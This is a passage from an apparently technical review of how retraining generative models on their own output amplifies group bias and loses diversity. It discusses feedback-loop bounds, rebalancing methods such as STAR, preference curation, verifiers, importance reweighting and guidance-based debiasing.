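If people tag half of the new photos, the limit is 2δ. If they tag a fifth, it is 5δ, and if they tag none, there is no limit.

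The result requires what Taori and Hashimoto call consistent calibration. The exaggeration must stay within δ for any mix of labels in the training data, because that mix changes from round to round. The bound δ must also not increase as the dataset grows.

They illustrate this with photos of women who work in healthcare and could be either doctors or nurses. Suppose two thirds of the training labels for such photos are "nurse", and the pictures don't show which job each woman has. A classifier that always picks the likelier label will call every woman a nurse. It will be right 67% of the time, but the next training set will contain a smaller share of doctors. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses will be right only 56% of the time, but it will preserve the proportions. Models that sample from what they have learned should therefore be more stable than models that choose the most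 probable answer.

Image generators sample by design, so in principle they are the stable kind. The theorem is about labels, but the same calculation applies to group shares if each new generator's shares are within δ of those in its training data. Khilar's diffusion model was off by about one percentage point for an average CIFAR-10 class. If later models did no worse and half of each round's new images were real, a class's share could drift by at most about 2 points in total. With no real images, it could drift by a point every round. Truncation and strong guidance weaken this protection because they favour typical images, much as the classifier favours the likelier label.

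### Testing the limit

Taori and Hashimoto first tested a classifier on CIFAR-style images that a diffusion model had generated. They selected the images so that half showed dogs, then ran 90 rounds of labelling and retraining. The share of images the classifier called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. The classifier also became more accurate because its training set grew tenfold, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

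Bias grew much more on imSitu, a collection of photos labeled with the activity shown and who is doing it. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which 60–80% of the people were women. Across these activities, women made up about 70% of the people. The first model, trained only on human labels, already labeled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied most of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. In activities where 20–40% of the people were women, the predicted share of women fell below 10%.

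Most of the increase in bias on imSitu happened before any feedback. The first model raised the share by 20 points, and the next 16 rounds raised it by another 5 to 7, partly because it was already close to 100%. With δ at 20 points, the limit is useless here because it allows a share of 110% even if people supply half of the new labels.

In a third experiment, Taori and Hashimoto had the language model GPT-2 complete sentences from the web, then trained later models on some of its completions. They compared nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the more likely candidates, with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

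The increase under beam search exceeded the calculated limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can underestimate it, and they had no guarantee that beam search met the calibration condition. When they trained GPT-2 for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, beam search behaved more like sampling and the final average was only 0.8.

A model can also drift in a direction that looks harmless. An automatic classifier classified about 23% of the original sentences as toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's completions and 11.5% under beam search. By Taori and Hashimoto's definition, the bias had still grown, because the model's output had moved further from the human text.

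### Chains of image generators

In these experiments, the models supplied labels or the ends of sentences, while the photos and prompts came from a fixed source. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) used models to generate the images too. They trained a generator on real images, then trained each later generator only on images from the one before. In each round, they also trained a new classifier on the latest images, using labels from the previous classifier. The generators were variational autoencoders, which tend to make blurrier pictures than GANs or diffusion models.

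Two of the four datasets, ColoredMNIST (handwritten digits) and ColoredSVHN (house numbers from street photographs), contained digits coloured red or green to create artificial groups. The classifiers had to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9). The other two datasets contained faces. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the groups were men and women, and the task was to predict a label for attractiveness. In FairFace, the groups combined race and age, and the task was to predict gender.

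Wyllie and colleagues ran the digit chains for 40 rounds and the face chains for 5 to 10. They considered a generator collapsed once its images were no longer useful for training a classifier. The table shows the results without STAR, the rebalancing method they also tested.

| Dataset | Groups in the real data | Round of collapse | Change in the generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 50% green, 50% red | 15 | Colours stay fairly even, but high digits reach about 80% |
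| ColoredSVHN | 54% green, 46% red | 5 | Green low digits rise from 42% to about 60% |
| CelebA | 58% women, 42% men | 1–5 | Men fall to 0% |
| FairFace | Seven races, two age bands | 1–5 | Images decay, but the reported balance holds |

The most dramatic result was on CelebA, where men disappeared within ten rounds even though they made up 42% of the photographs. That is far too many to vanish by chance, so the cause must be systematic. The faces may have blurred into an average that the classifier read as a woman, since something similar happened with digits. ColoredMNIST images gradually merged into a shape like an 8, which is a high digit, so high digits took over. The house numbers came to resemble a 3 as they decayed.

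If so, the 0% figure partly reflects how the classifier labels blurry faces. The classifier was 97.6% accurate on real photographs, but it may not be as accurate on collapsed images. The result still shows that a large group can disappear from a generator's recognisable output, but not that men would disappear as quickly in a loop whose images stayed sharp.

The generated data did not always shift towards the original majority. Most CelebA faces were labelled "attractive", but the generated ones drifted towards "unattractive". Wyllie and colleagues also varied the starting proportions of ColoredMNIST, including versions in which one colour made up 90% of the digits, and found little effect on what the generators eventually produced. In these chains, how the images degraded seems to have mattered more than which group was larger at the start.

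In an apparent counterexample, Wyllie and colleagues report that FairFace kept its class and group balance as the images deteriorated, but this is doubtful for race. The classifier that labelled race was only 62% accurate, and it did far better on white faces than on any other group. They also describe the FairFace training batches as mostly older white men, and note that the first generator produced too few faces of other races. The balance may therefore hold for gender and age while hiding an early loss of racial variety.

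Bias also grew when only the labels changed. In a separate experiment, Wyllie and colleagues kept the first generator and passed labels from one classifier to the next. Over 40 rounds, accuracy on the coloured digits fell by 10–15%. On ColoredSVHN, the gap between how often the two colours received the favoured label rose by about 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. When Wyllie and colleagues compared each classifier with the one before it instead of with the original data, accuracy looked close to 100% and the groups seemed to receive almost equal treatment, so a developer who no longer had the original data could miss the whole decline.

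Evidence from medical images agrees with the CelebA result. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), 53% of the real images came from men. By the fourth generation of models trained on generated images, the male share had reached 70%, and the patients' ages had clustered around 60. With 1,000 images per round, chance would typically move the share by about 3 points over four rounds, so a rise of 17 points suggests a systematic error.

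That rise averages about 4 points per round. Jain and colleagues' StyleGAN2 missed its target shares by a similar amount after training once on balanced faces. If a model repeated an error of that size in the same direction every round, a moderate skew could become severe within a few rounds.

### Replacing photographs with Stable Diffusion images

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when generated images spread through the web and end up in ordinary training sets. They used the captions from two datasets of captioned photographs, CC3M and COCO, as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the photographs with the generated versions.

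They trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on about 2.8 million CC3M images, and two captioning models, ClipCap and a standard Transformer, on COCO. None of these models generates images, and each trained for only one round. The experiment therefore tests whether bias passes from a generator to other models, not whether it builds up as a generator is repeatedly retrained on its own output.

One test of OpenCLIP measured how often the right picture appeared among the model's top five matches for a caption. For the captioning models, Chen and colleagues removed words such as "woman" from the captions and measured how much better a classifier could guess a person's gender or skin tone from the model's captions than from human ones. A higher score means that the model's captions are more stereotyped.

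| Measure | Photographs only | Generated images only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP matches, men and women | 6.9% and 5.7% | 5.1% and 5.1% |
| OpenCLIP matches, best and worst age group | 9.1% and 6.2% | 9.1% and 4.2% |
| OpenCLIP matches, lighter and darker skin | 6.7% and 5.3% | 5.7% and 3.7% |
| Skin-tone score, ClipCap | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Skin-tone score, Transformer | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Gender score, ClipCap | 3.6 | 3.5 |
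| Gender score, Transformer | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The gender gap in OpenCLIP closed, but only because results for men got worse faster than results for women. The widest age gap grew from 2.9 to 4.9 points. Half of the OpenCLIP comparisons showed no clear trend, and some of the apparent trends are unreliable. The Transformer's gender score, for example, rose to 7.6 with 20% generated images, then fell to 2.2 with 100%. Results by ethnicity are even less certain. The test set had only 16 images of Middle Eastern people, so one image changes that group's score by about 6 points.

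Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed results. The first is that the photographs were already skewed in much the same way as Stable Diffusion's images. The CC3M test set had about ten times as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin, and COCO's had more than twice as many men as women. Replacing these photographs with similarly skewed images should therefore change little.

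The second is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 often blurs faces, especially in pictures of several people. A model can't learn much about gender or age from a blurred face, so the blur may have hidden some of the generator's bias. This fits the smaller gender gap but not the wider age gap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this benefit would be temporary, because newer generators may draw clearer faces.

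The captions probably also helped keep group shares stable. People had written them to describe real photographs, and when a caption mentioned a woman, Stable Diffusion usually generated one. The model determined a person's gender or race only where the caption didn't specify it. Group shares would be less constrained in a loop that generates images without such captions.

*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) describes another image experiment, in which a generator and a classifier train together over several rounds, with generated images added to the classifier's data. Across three datasets, bias changed in different ways instead of rising steadily.

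### Five rounds of generated biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) argue that bias can rise before a model shows clear signs of collapse. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. They then trained it for five more rounds, each time on biographies that the latest model had written.

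The model generated the biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human-written biography, so about half of the resulting text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human-written examples.

To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues gave the model a real biography and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as attorney or paralegal. The equal-opportunity gap compares how often the model is right about men and about women in each profession, then combines the 28 differences, giving large ones more weight. They tracked general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. The table compares training on each of the two kinds of generated text with a control that kept training on the human biographies.

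| Extra rounds | Human text: gap, MMLU | Seeded: gap, MMLU | Few-shot: gap, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2, 42.1 | 13.2, 42.1 | 13.2, 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6, 40.3 | 15.8, 42.0 | 16.4, 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3, 38.2 | 15.4, 39.5 | 18.8, 38.8 |
| 3 | 12.4, 36.3 | 15.9, 35.5 | 15.6, 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6, 34.6 | 20.4, 33.8 | 13.9, 26.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4, 32.1 | 13.5, 24.6 |

With seeded generation, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. Attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gaps that make up the score, so the average would have risen much less without them. At the start, the model was right about male attorneys 20.5 points more often than about female ones, and after five rounds the difference was 49 points. For nurses, the advantage for women grew from 9 points to 43, and both changes follow familiar stereotypes.

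With few-shot generation, the gap peaked at 18.8 and ended at 13.5, almost where it began. By then the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, so the drop was not a recovery. For attorneys, the gap rose from 20.5 to 43.8 points in the first two rounds, then fell to 0.2 by the fifth. We would expect a gap near zero from a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer, right or wrong.

### Did bias rise before quality fell?

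Part of the argument for an early rise in bias relies on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over the five seeded rounds, but Proskurina and colleagues calculated it on each round's training data. Generated text may become easier to predict as it becomes more uniform, and extra training makes familiar text easier to predict. Perplexity also fell to 12.0 in the control, so we can't conclude from it that the models' quality held up.

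MMLU doesn't straightforwardly support the claim either, because the score fell from 42.1 to 32.1 with seeded generation. By the third round, it had lost more than 6 points, while the gap had grown by less than 3. The largest jump in bias came only in the fourth round.

The control is better evidence. After four extra rounds on human text, MMLU had fallen to 34.6, almost as low as the 33.8 with seeded text. Most of the decline therefore came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whether people or a model wrote them. But the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 with human text and reached 20.4 with seeded text. In the few-shot runs, MMLU matched the control for two rounds while the gap grew, and fell well below the control only from the third round. So bias rose before generated text caused any visible extra loss of ability.

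The increase of 2.7 points in the first seeded round could be mostly noise, because the paper reports no error bars and the gap moved by up to 2 points in the control alone. Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. SoFA, a test of stereotypes about social groups, showed bias doubling with seeded generation. On CrowS-Pairs, another stereotype test, the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotypical sentence fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

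Proskurina and colleagues also tried restarting training from scratch each round, using the previous model only to write the biographies. After five rounds, the gap was 17.9 with seeded text and 18.9 with few-shot text, while MMLU scores stayed at 39.1 and 37.3. Bias can evidently pass through the data alone, without repeatedly training the same model. These models kept more of their ability, which is probably why the few-shot gap did not disappear as it had before.

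### Why the results differ

"Bias" means different things in these experiments. Chen and colleagues and Proskurina and colleagues mostly measured how well a model performs for each group, or which stereotypes it has learned. Only the image-chain experiments and the medical study directly measured representation bias. A captioning model can become less accurate at describing women without any change in how many women a generator draws.

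Real data also limited the damage more in some experiments than in others. Wyllie and colleagues' main chains used no real data after the first round, so Taori and Hashimoto's formula sets no limit on how much their bias could grow. When Wyllie and colleagues mixed real digits into the training data for ColoredMNIST, the high digits took over more slowly. Chen and colleagues' models went through only one round, so they could not build up bias over several.

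Bias does not always grow from its starting level, either. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) followed text from the language model Gemma over three rounds, using earlier outputs as new inputs, and describes gender bias as moving towards an equilibrium. If a model's output tends to return to a certain level of bias, data that starts below that level will become more biased and data that starts above it will become less biased. The Gemma experiment is weak evidence about retraining, since reusing a model's output as a prompt need not change the model itself.

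For GANs and diffusion models, how developers generate the training images may matter as much as the number of retraining rounds. The next model would learn any skew caused by the sampler settings, such as the skews Roos and colleagues measured, as if it were real. It would also have no examples of a group that truncation had removed.

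## Does rebalancing in every round prevent the damage?

Rebalancing the training images in every round keeps each group's share near its target, as long as the classifier labels images correctly and the generator still produces every group. It doesn't stop the images within each group from becoming more alike, and measuring group shares won't reveal that loss of variety.

### Steady shares, shrinking variety

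Suppose each image is a single number, and the images of two groups follow two separate bell curves. In every round, the developer keeps exactly 50 images of each group and fits a new curve to each set by maximum likelihood. The group shares stay at 50/50 indefinitely. But each refit loses a little variance, as in the earlier example with a single curve, and here the loss is one part in 50:

expected variance within each group after 50 rounds = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the original

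In the median run, about 13% is left. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that a bell curve in many dimensions also shrinks to a single point when each round's data replace the previous round's.

Quotas do change which group loses variety fastest. The table compares quotas with a loop that keeps 100 images per round, split 4 to 96. For simplicity, the table assumes this split doesn't drift.

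| Group | Images per round | Expected variance left after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare group, no quotas | 4 | 6% | almost none |
| Common group, no quotas | 96 | 90% | 59% |
| Either group, equal quotas | 50 | 82% | 36% |

Equal quotas help the rare group a great deal because the developer fits that group's curve to more images. The common group loses slightly, and the variety within both groups still shrinks.

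Much larger samples would make this loss negligible. But selection that favours typical images can still quickly reduce the variety within each group, however carefully the developer enforces the quotas.

### How STAR rebalances a batch

Wyllie and colleagues tried repeated rebalancing in the same chains of models in which men had disappeared from the CelebA faces. Their algorithm, STAR, takes its name from algorithmic reparation, a proposal to use machine learning to redress past harm to marginalised groups. It builds each training batch of b images as follows:

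1. Draw a pool of b + r images from the previous generator. The extra r images are the resampling budget, which stands for the cost of intervening. It was 25% of a batch for three datasets and 33% for ColoredSVHN.
2. Use classifiers to label each image by group and by class.
3. Give every combination of group and class an equal quota. With two groups and two classes, each quota is b/4.
4. Fill each quota from the pool as far as possible.
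5. If some combinations fall short, fill the rest of the batch at random. The paper's text takes these images from what remains of the pool, while its printed algorithm draws new ones from the generator.
6. Train the next model on the batch.

For ColoredMNIST, a batch has 256 images, so the pool has 320 and each of the four combinations has a quota of 64. Two of the combinations each make up 15% of the original data, so each has about 48 images in the pool. STAR uses all of them and fills the 32 empty places with leftover images from the two larger combinations. Each smaller combination rises from 15% to 18.75% of the batch, or to 20.6% if STAR fills the empty places with new images instead.

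With the leftover method, a 25% budget can thus multiply a rare combination's share by at most 1.25 per round. If each generator reproduced its batches exactly, a combination at 15% would reach its 25% quota in three rounds, but one at 4% would need nine. The face generators in these chains collapsed within five rounds, so such a gradual correction could come too late.

### What STAR achieved

Wyllie and colleagues applied STAR to the classifiers in some experiments and to the generators in others. In chains where only the classifiers changed, STAR made predictions more equal between groups on three of the four datasets. In chains where the generators changed too, STAR worked better on the generators than on the classifiers. The table compares these uses.

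| Dataset | STAR on classifiers, generator fixed | STAR on generators |
|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Favoured labels became more evenly distributed, but the gap in error rates grew after round 15 | Fairer predictions, at some cost in accuracy |
| ColoredSVHN | Fairer predictions, at some cost in accuracy | More balanced images, but less equal predictions than with STAR on the classifiers |
| CelebA | Fairer and more accurate predictions | More balanced images, but still short of equal shares |
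| FairFace | No clear improvement | Large gaps between races remained |

A class can keep its correct share while its images degrade. On ColoredSVHN, STAR kept the class of low digits near its original 60% of the images even as the house numbers decayed into shapes like a 3. Wyllie and colleagues also tracked how well each generator fitted its predecessor's images, and STAR changed that fit only slightly. They didn't measure diversity within groups directly.

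STAR failed most clearly on FairFace. The dataset's races, age bands and genders make 28 combinations, and the first generator produced too few faces of the rarer ones for STAR to fill their quotas. Multiplying a share near zero by 1.25 leaves it near zero. The race classifier was also unreliable, so some of the images counted toward a quota probably belonged to other combinations. The photographs had roughly equal numbers of each race, so neither problem came from imbalance in them.

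Wyllie and colleagues warn that STAR could also harm the groups it promotes. If the algorithm selects minority images more often than majority ones, the minority images pass through more rounds and are exposed to more labelling mistakes, so their part of the data may collapse sooner. The bell-curve example suggests the opposite for sampling error, because a rare group does better when each round includes more of its images. The warning is more convincing for errors that repeat, such as a texture that grows stronger each time a model copies it. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

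Adding real images changed which use of STAR worked best. In a further ColoredMNIST experiment, where half of each generator's training data was real, STAR on the classifiers did substantially better than STAR on the generators. This was because the researchers drew the real images in proportions that followed the previous classifier's predictions, to imitate people abandoning a system that serves them badly. A fairer classifier therefore led to a more balanced set of real images, which protected every group from collapse.

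### Selection by preference

STAR selects images by group, but people usually select the ones they like. Image services often show several versions of a picture, and the version a user picks may end up in a later training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out where such a loop leads. A user sees K images and chooses each with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a score for how much people like image x. If K is large and the next model learns the chosen images perfectly, then

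new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all images)

In every round, images that score above the average score become more common. Suppose two images start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1. After 50 rounds, the higher-scoring one is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Eventually, only the images with the highest score remain, in their original proportions relative to each other.

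Group quotas follow a different rule:

new probability of x = old probability of x × (target share of its group) / (current share of its group)

This factor is the same for every image in a group, and it equals 1 once the group reaches its target. Quotas therefore have no further effect at that point, while preferences keep changing the output until the scores no longer vary. But a developer who fills the quotas with the images that a classifier labels most confidently combines the two rules. The group shares will stay on target while each group narrows towards the faces that are easiest for the classifier to label.

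Ferbach and colleagues observed a related effect on CIFAR-10 with a flow-matching model, a close relative of diffusion models. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 based on a score. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an airplane, the model came to generate almost only airplanes. They also tried scoring each image by the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted. This score didn't explicitly favor any class, but the class shares still grew steadily more uneven, evidently because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

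### Keeping a fixed reference set

Mixing real photographs into every round changed the second result. When each round used two real photographs for every selected image, the class shares stayed roughly equal, and average confidence rose before levelling off.

The reason is visible in the formula for the mixture. If each round uses λ selected images for every reference image, then

new distribution = [1/(1 + λ)] × reference distribution + [λ/(1 + λ)] × selected distribution

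The second term can't be negative, so no group can fall below 1/(1 + λ) of its share in the reference set. At λ = 1/2, a group keeps at least two thirds of that share, and a CIFAR-10 class that starts at 10% can't fall below 6.7%. This bound assumes that each model reproduces its training mixture exactly, and it protects a group's share equally whether that share is skewed or balanced.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that samples from the first model can serve as the reference images in place of photographs and stabilise the loop around that model. A developer without the original photographs could therefore keep the first balanced synthetic dataset and include it in every later round. That should limit further losses, but it can't add variety that the first generator never had.

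A reference set protects group shares even when some of the people choosing images are hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a company that sends fake users to pick bad images on a rival's service. The model still moves towards what real users like if the fake users' preferences correlate positively with theirs, but it may not if the correlation is negative. Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not enough to defend against this. Their evidence is that the guaranteed minimum for user satisfaction drops below its starting level, so satisfaction could fall but need not. The minimum group shares in the mixture formula still hold, because they don't depend on who selects the images.

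*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which users' preferences also change, gradually shifting towards whatever the model shows them most. Without reference data, any item with a large enough early advantage takes over, and users' tastes settle on it too. With enough reference data in every round, the loop reaches the same outcome whatever its starting point. A group classifier that keeps learning from generated images could get stuck in a similar way, because its standard for judging the images would shift with them.

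### Correcting and verifying the images

A loop can also improve if an outside source adds information the generator lacks. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, repair generated examples before training on them. Their models generate human movement, and a physics simulator corrects motions that a body could not perform. They prove that an ideal correction makes the loop exponentially more stable, and in their experiments an imperfect one still prevented collapse when the ratio of synthetic to real data was high. There is no equivalent tool for faces that could supply the variety missing within a group.

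A verifier rejects bad examples rather than repairing them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for linear regression, where the verifier accepts a data point only if it lies close enough to the verifier's prediction. Filtering makes the next model's estimates less noisy but pulls them towards the verifier's errors. One round helps if the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias. Over many rounds, the model's estimates converge on the verifier's, even if those are wrong.

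For example, suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.5, and the first model's estimate is −1. If each round closes 20% of the remaining gap between the two estimates, the model's estimate after five rounds is 0.01, very close to the true value. After ten rounds it is 0.34, and it continues towards 0.5. A developer who saw only the first five rounds would think the method was working.

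Yi and colleagues also tested image generation on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained a variational autoencoder on just 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round, a verifier scored how real each image looked, and the researchers kept the top 10% for each digit. Selecting within each digit was a form of rebalancing, because it kept the easiest digits from dominating the training data.

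With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, FID improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best. A model trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers, FID levelled off sooner or got worse. Retraining without a verifier degraded the images badly, even though the generator took the wanted digit as an input and could have produced all ten digits equally often.

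The experiment shows that a loop with balanced classes can improve for many rounds, but the improvement came from photographs that only the verifier had seen. The verifier had learned from 120 times as many photographs as the generator. It also rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate, which Yi and colleagues give as one reason for the plateau.

Verification has worked elsewhere too. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on unfiltered synthetic data, and in some cases better than training on the full human-written dataset. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) describes a method that removes unrealistic images by checking the structure of a diffusion model's internal representations, because this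 structure deteriorates over the rounds. On a fixed training budget, the method gave better and more stable images than competing methods. It assumes that the image classes stay the same across rounds.

### When a group classifier adds outside information

A group classifier can keep group shares from drifting, as a verifier does for quality, but only if its knowledge comes from outside the loop. The classifier in Jain and colleagues' face experiment met this condition, because it can't have learned about race from the unlabelled FFHQ photographs. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on the same photographs as the GAN, so the only knowledge it added was the class labels.

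Neither classifier supplied any information about variety. A group classifier assigns the same label to a thousand different Black faces as to a thousand copies of one. In the terms of Yi and colleagues, it has beliefs about group membership but none about what the full range of a group looks like. Repeated selection can therefore move the group shares towards the target but cannot restore lost variety.

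Even as an anchor for shares, the classifier helps only if it doesn't repeat its mistakes after retraining. In the earlier example of label contamination, rebalancing with a classifier raised a minority's true share from 4% to 33%, instead of the intended 50%. If the classifier's errors are random, rebalancing the next generator's output raises the true share to about 49%, because minority images are now common and false ones make up much less of the selection. If the errors repeat, the classifier already labels 50% of the output as minority, so rebalancing changes nothing and the true share stays at 33%. A person checking the selected minority images could remove both kinds of error in the first round, avoiding the further loss of variety that a second round may bring.

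It is harder to decide whether to update the classifier between rounds. In the chains by Wyllie and colleagues, each classifier inherited its predecessor's mistakes. But when a fixed classifier supplied the labels, the models trained on them were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on both digit datasets, because the fixed classifier could no longer label the degraded images reliably. The chain with updated classifiers stayed more accurate but treated the groups much less equally. Fresh labels from people would avoid this trade-off, but they cost more each round.

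### Is one round safe?

Jain and colleagues rely on retraining only once and generating diverse images to keep the risk of collapse small. Stopping after one round is sensible, because the class shares of their CIFAR-10 generator left little for a second round to correct.

The argument from diversity is weaker, because neither their search nor their edits to each face ensure that a group's images cover everything the original generator could produce, and recall fell in both experiments.

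It can also be hard to know how many rounds have already happened. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large collection of web images used to train generators, already contains synthetic images. A model trained on such a collection has partly been through a round before anyone tries to correct it. Another round happens if someone else trains a model on the corrected model's images.

A direct test would start from one GAN trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and retrain it in four separate chains of five rounds each. Every chain would use the same number of training images per round.

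| Training images in each round | What the chain adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Random output of the previous model | The effect of retraining alone |
| Balanced output, found by random sampling | Equal class shares |
| Balanced output, found by latent search | A possibly narrower choice of images within each class |
| Half new balanced output from random sampling, half the first round's balanced set | A fixed reference |

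After every round, the researchers would measure recall for each class against 1,000 test photographs of that class that no model had trained on. They should watch rare classes most closely, because Xie and Hu report that performance on rare content deteriorates early in a loop. A classifier trained on the full, balanced dataset could estimate each class's share of the output, and people could check a sample. The researchers would also do several training runs per chain to estimate how much of any difference is due to chance.

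If Jain and colleagues are right that the danger comes from repeated retraining, recall within each class should barely fall in the first round and then decline in later ones. If latent search is the main cause of the lost variety, recall should drop sharply in the first round of its chain but not in the chain with random sampling. A sharp first drop in all four chains would mean that retraining on generated images is enough to cause the damage, and a developer could not avoid it by stopping after one round.

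## When is retraining better than the alternatives?

Retraining a generator on its own balanced images doesn't require the original photographs. It also puts the correction inside the model, so later images need no extra computation. A developer who still has the photographs could instead change how training uses them, or collect more. A developer could also leave the model unchanged and steer each image during generation. Someone who only wants a fair image classifier may not need to correct the generator.

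### Reweighting the photographs

Suppose the training photographs follow a skewed distribution p_bias, and the developer wants a model of p_ref, which contains the same kinds of image in better proportions. Training minimises the average of a loss ℓ(x) over the images. The average under p_ref can be written using the skewed distribution:

Σ p_ref(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_bias(x) × [p_ref(x)/p_bias(x)] × ℓ(x)

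So a developer can train on the skewed photographs and get the wanted average by multiplying each photograph's loss by the importance weight

w(x) = p_ref(x)/p_bias(x)

If the two distributions differ only in their group shares, the weight is a group's target share divided by its current share. For a group with a current share of 4% and a target of 50%, the weight is 12.5, the same factor as in the formula for rebalancing a generator's output. Weighting real images and rebalancing generated ones both aim at the same distribution.

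Nobody knows the true probability of a photograph, so Choi and colleagues estimated the ratio. They took a small reference dataset with roughly the wanted proportions and trained a classifier to tell its images from the skewed ones. If the classifier gives a probability c that a photograph came from the reference set, then

w(x) = γ × c/(1 − c)

where γ is the number of skewed images per reference image in the classifier's training data. With equal numbers of each, a photograph with c = 0.926 gets a weight of 12.5. Neither dataset needs group labels. Jain and colleagues also credit this approach to Grover, Song and colleagues, who in 2019 proposed importance weights for correcting trained generators.

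Choi and colleagues tested the method by training BigGAN on celebrity faces. Compared with baselines, the method reduced bias by 49.3% when a single attribute was split 90 to 10, and by 23.9% when the split was 80 to 20. The average reduction was 32.5% when several attributes were skewed, and about half of the bias remained even in the best case.

### When the rare group has few photographs

Giving each of FFHQ's roughly 2,800 Black faces a weight of 12.5 makes them count as 35,000 but adds no new faces. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many unweighted images would be equally informative. It is about 10,750 for FFHQ's 70,000 photographs when the target is 50% Black faces.

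Large weights can also make training erratic. A random batch of 32 photographs contains no member of a 4% group 27% of the time. When it contains exactly one, that photograph carries 44% of the batch's total weight. Choi and colleagues warn of this problem, although they didn't encounter it. Weighting also can't restore a group that is missing from the photographs. If the photographs are already balanced, every weight is 1, so the method can't correct bias that the model adds.

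Retraining on generated images can supply every batch with different images from the rare group, so no single image dominates, although the method is still limited by the shortage of real images from that group.

Jain and colleagues found that retraining produced a much lower fairness discrepancy than an adapted form of reweighting, but their comparison provides little evidence about the original reweighting method. They had no reference dataset, so they weighted each photograph by an equal target share divided by the share of the group that an auxiliary classifier assigned to it. On faces, this left the discrepancy at 0.459, compared with 0.453 for the uncorrected model and 0.095 after retraining. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.231, 0.228 and 0.028.

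It is also odd that reweighting had no effect. The smallest CIFAR-10 class still had about 500 photographs and needed a weight of only about 4, so reweighting should have raised its share at least partway to the target. Scarcity alone probably doesn't explain the failure, and the way the weights entered the GAN's loss may have mattered.

Of these remedies, only collecting more photographs adds real information about the group. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the GAN trained on the full, balanced set of photographs covered much more of the variety in the reference images than the retrained one did. A model trained only on a small balanced collection would have good proportions but poor images, as Choi and colleagues point out. A developer can instead use the collection to fine-tune the biased model, as Jain and colleagues describe in earlier work. If a developer can get a few thousand new photographs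 of the rare group, they will probably help more than millions of synthetic ones.

### Steering each image

Early methods for correcting diffusion models during generation used text to guide them. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to ordinary guidance that pushes the image towards one description, such as a female person, and away from its opposite. For each image, the system randomly picks which of the two to push towards. A 50% chance of each should give balanced output if the push always works, and other probabilities give other targets. The method corrects only prompts that someone has added to a lookup table.

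He, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measure the bias first and set the strength of the push accordingly. Their method, iterative distribution alignment, generates 100 images, counts the groups with CLIP, and updates a weight for each group:

new weight = old weight + α × (measured share − equal share)

The model then steers away from groups with positive weights and towards those with negative ones. Stable Diffusion drew 74% men at first, so the initial weights were +0.24 for men and −0.24 for women. The share of men fell to 48% after one update and 49% after two. Among six skin types, the share with the lightest fell from 38% to 19%, and the share with the least common rose from 4% to 17%. The balance is less exact than it looks, because the margin of error with 100 images is about 10 points for a share near one half, and the same classifier set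 the weights and measured the result.

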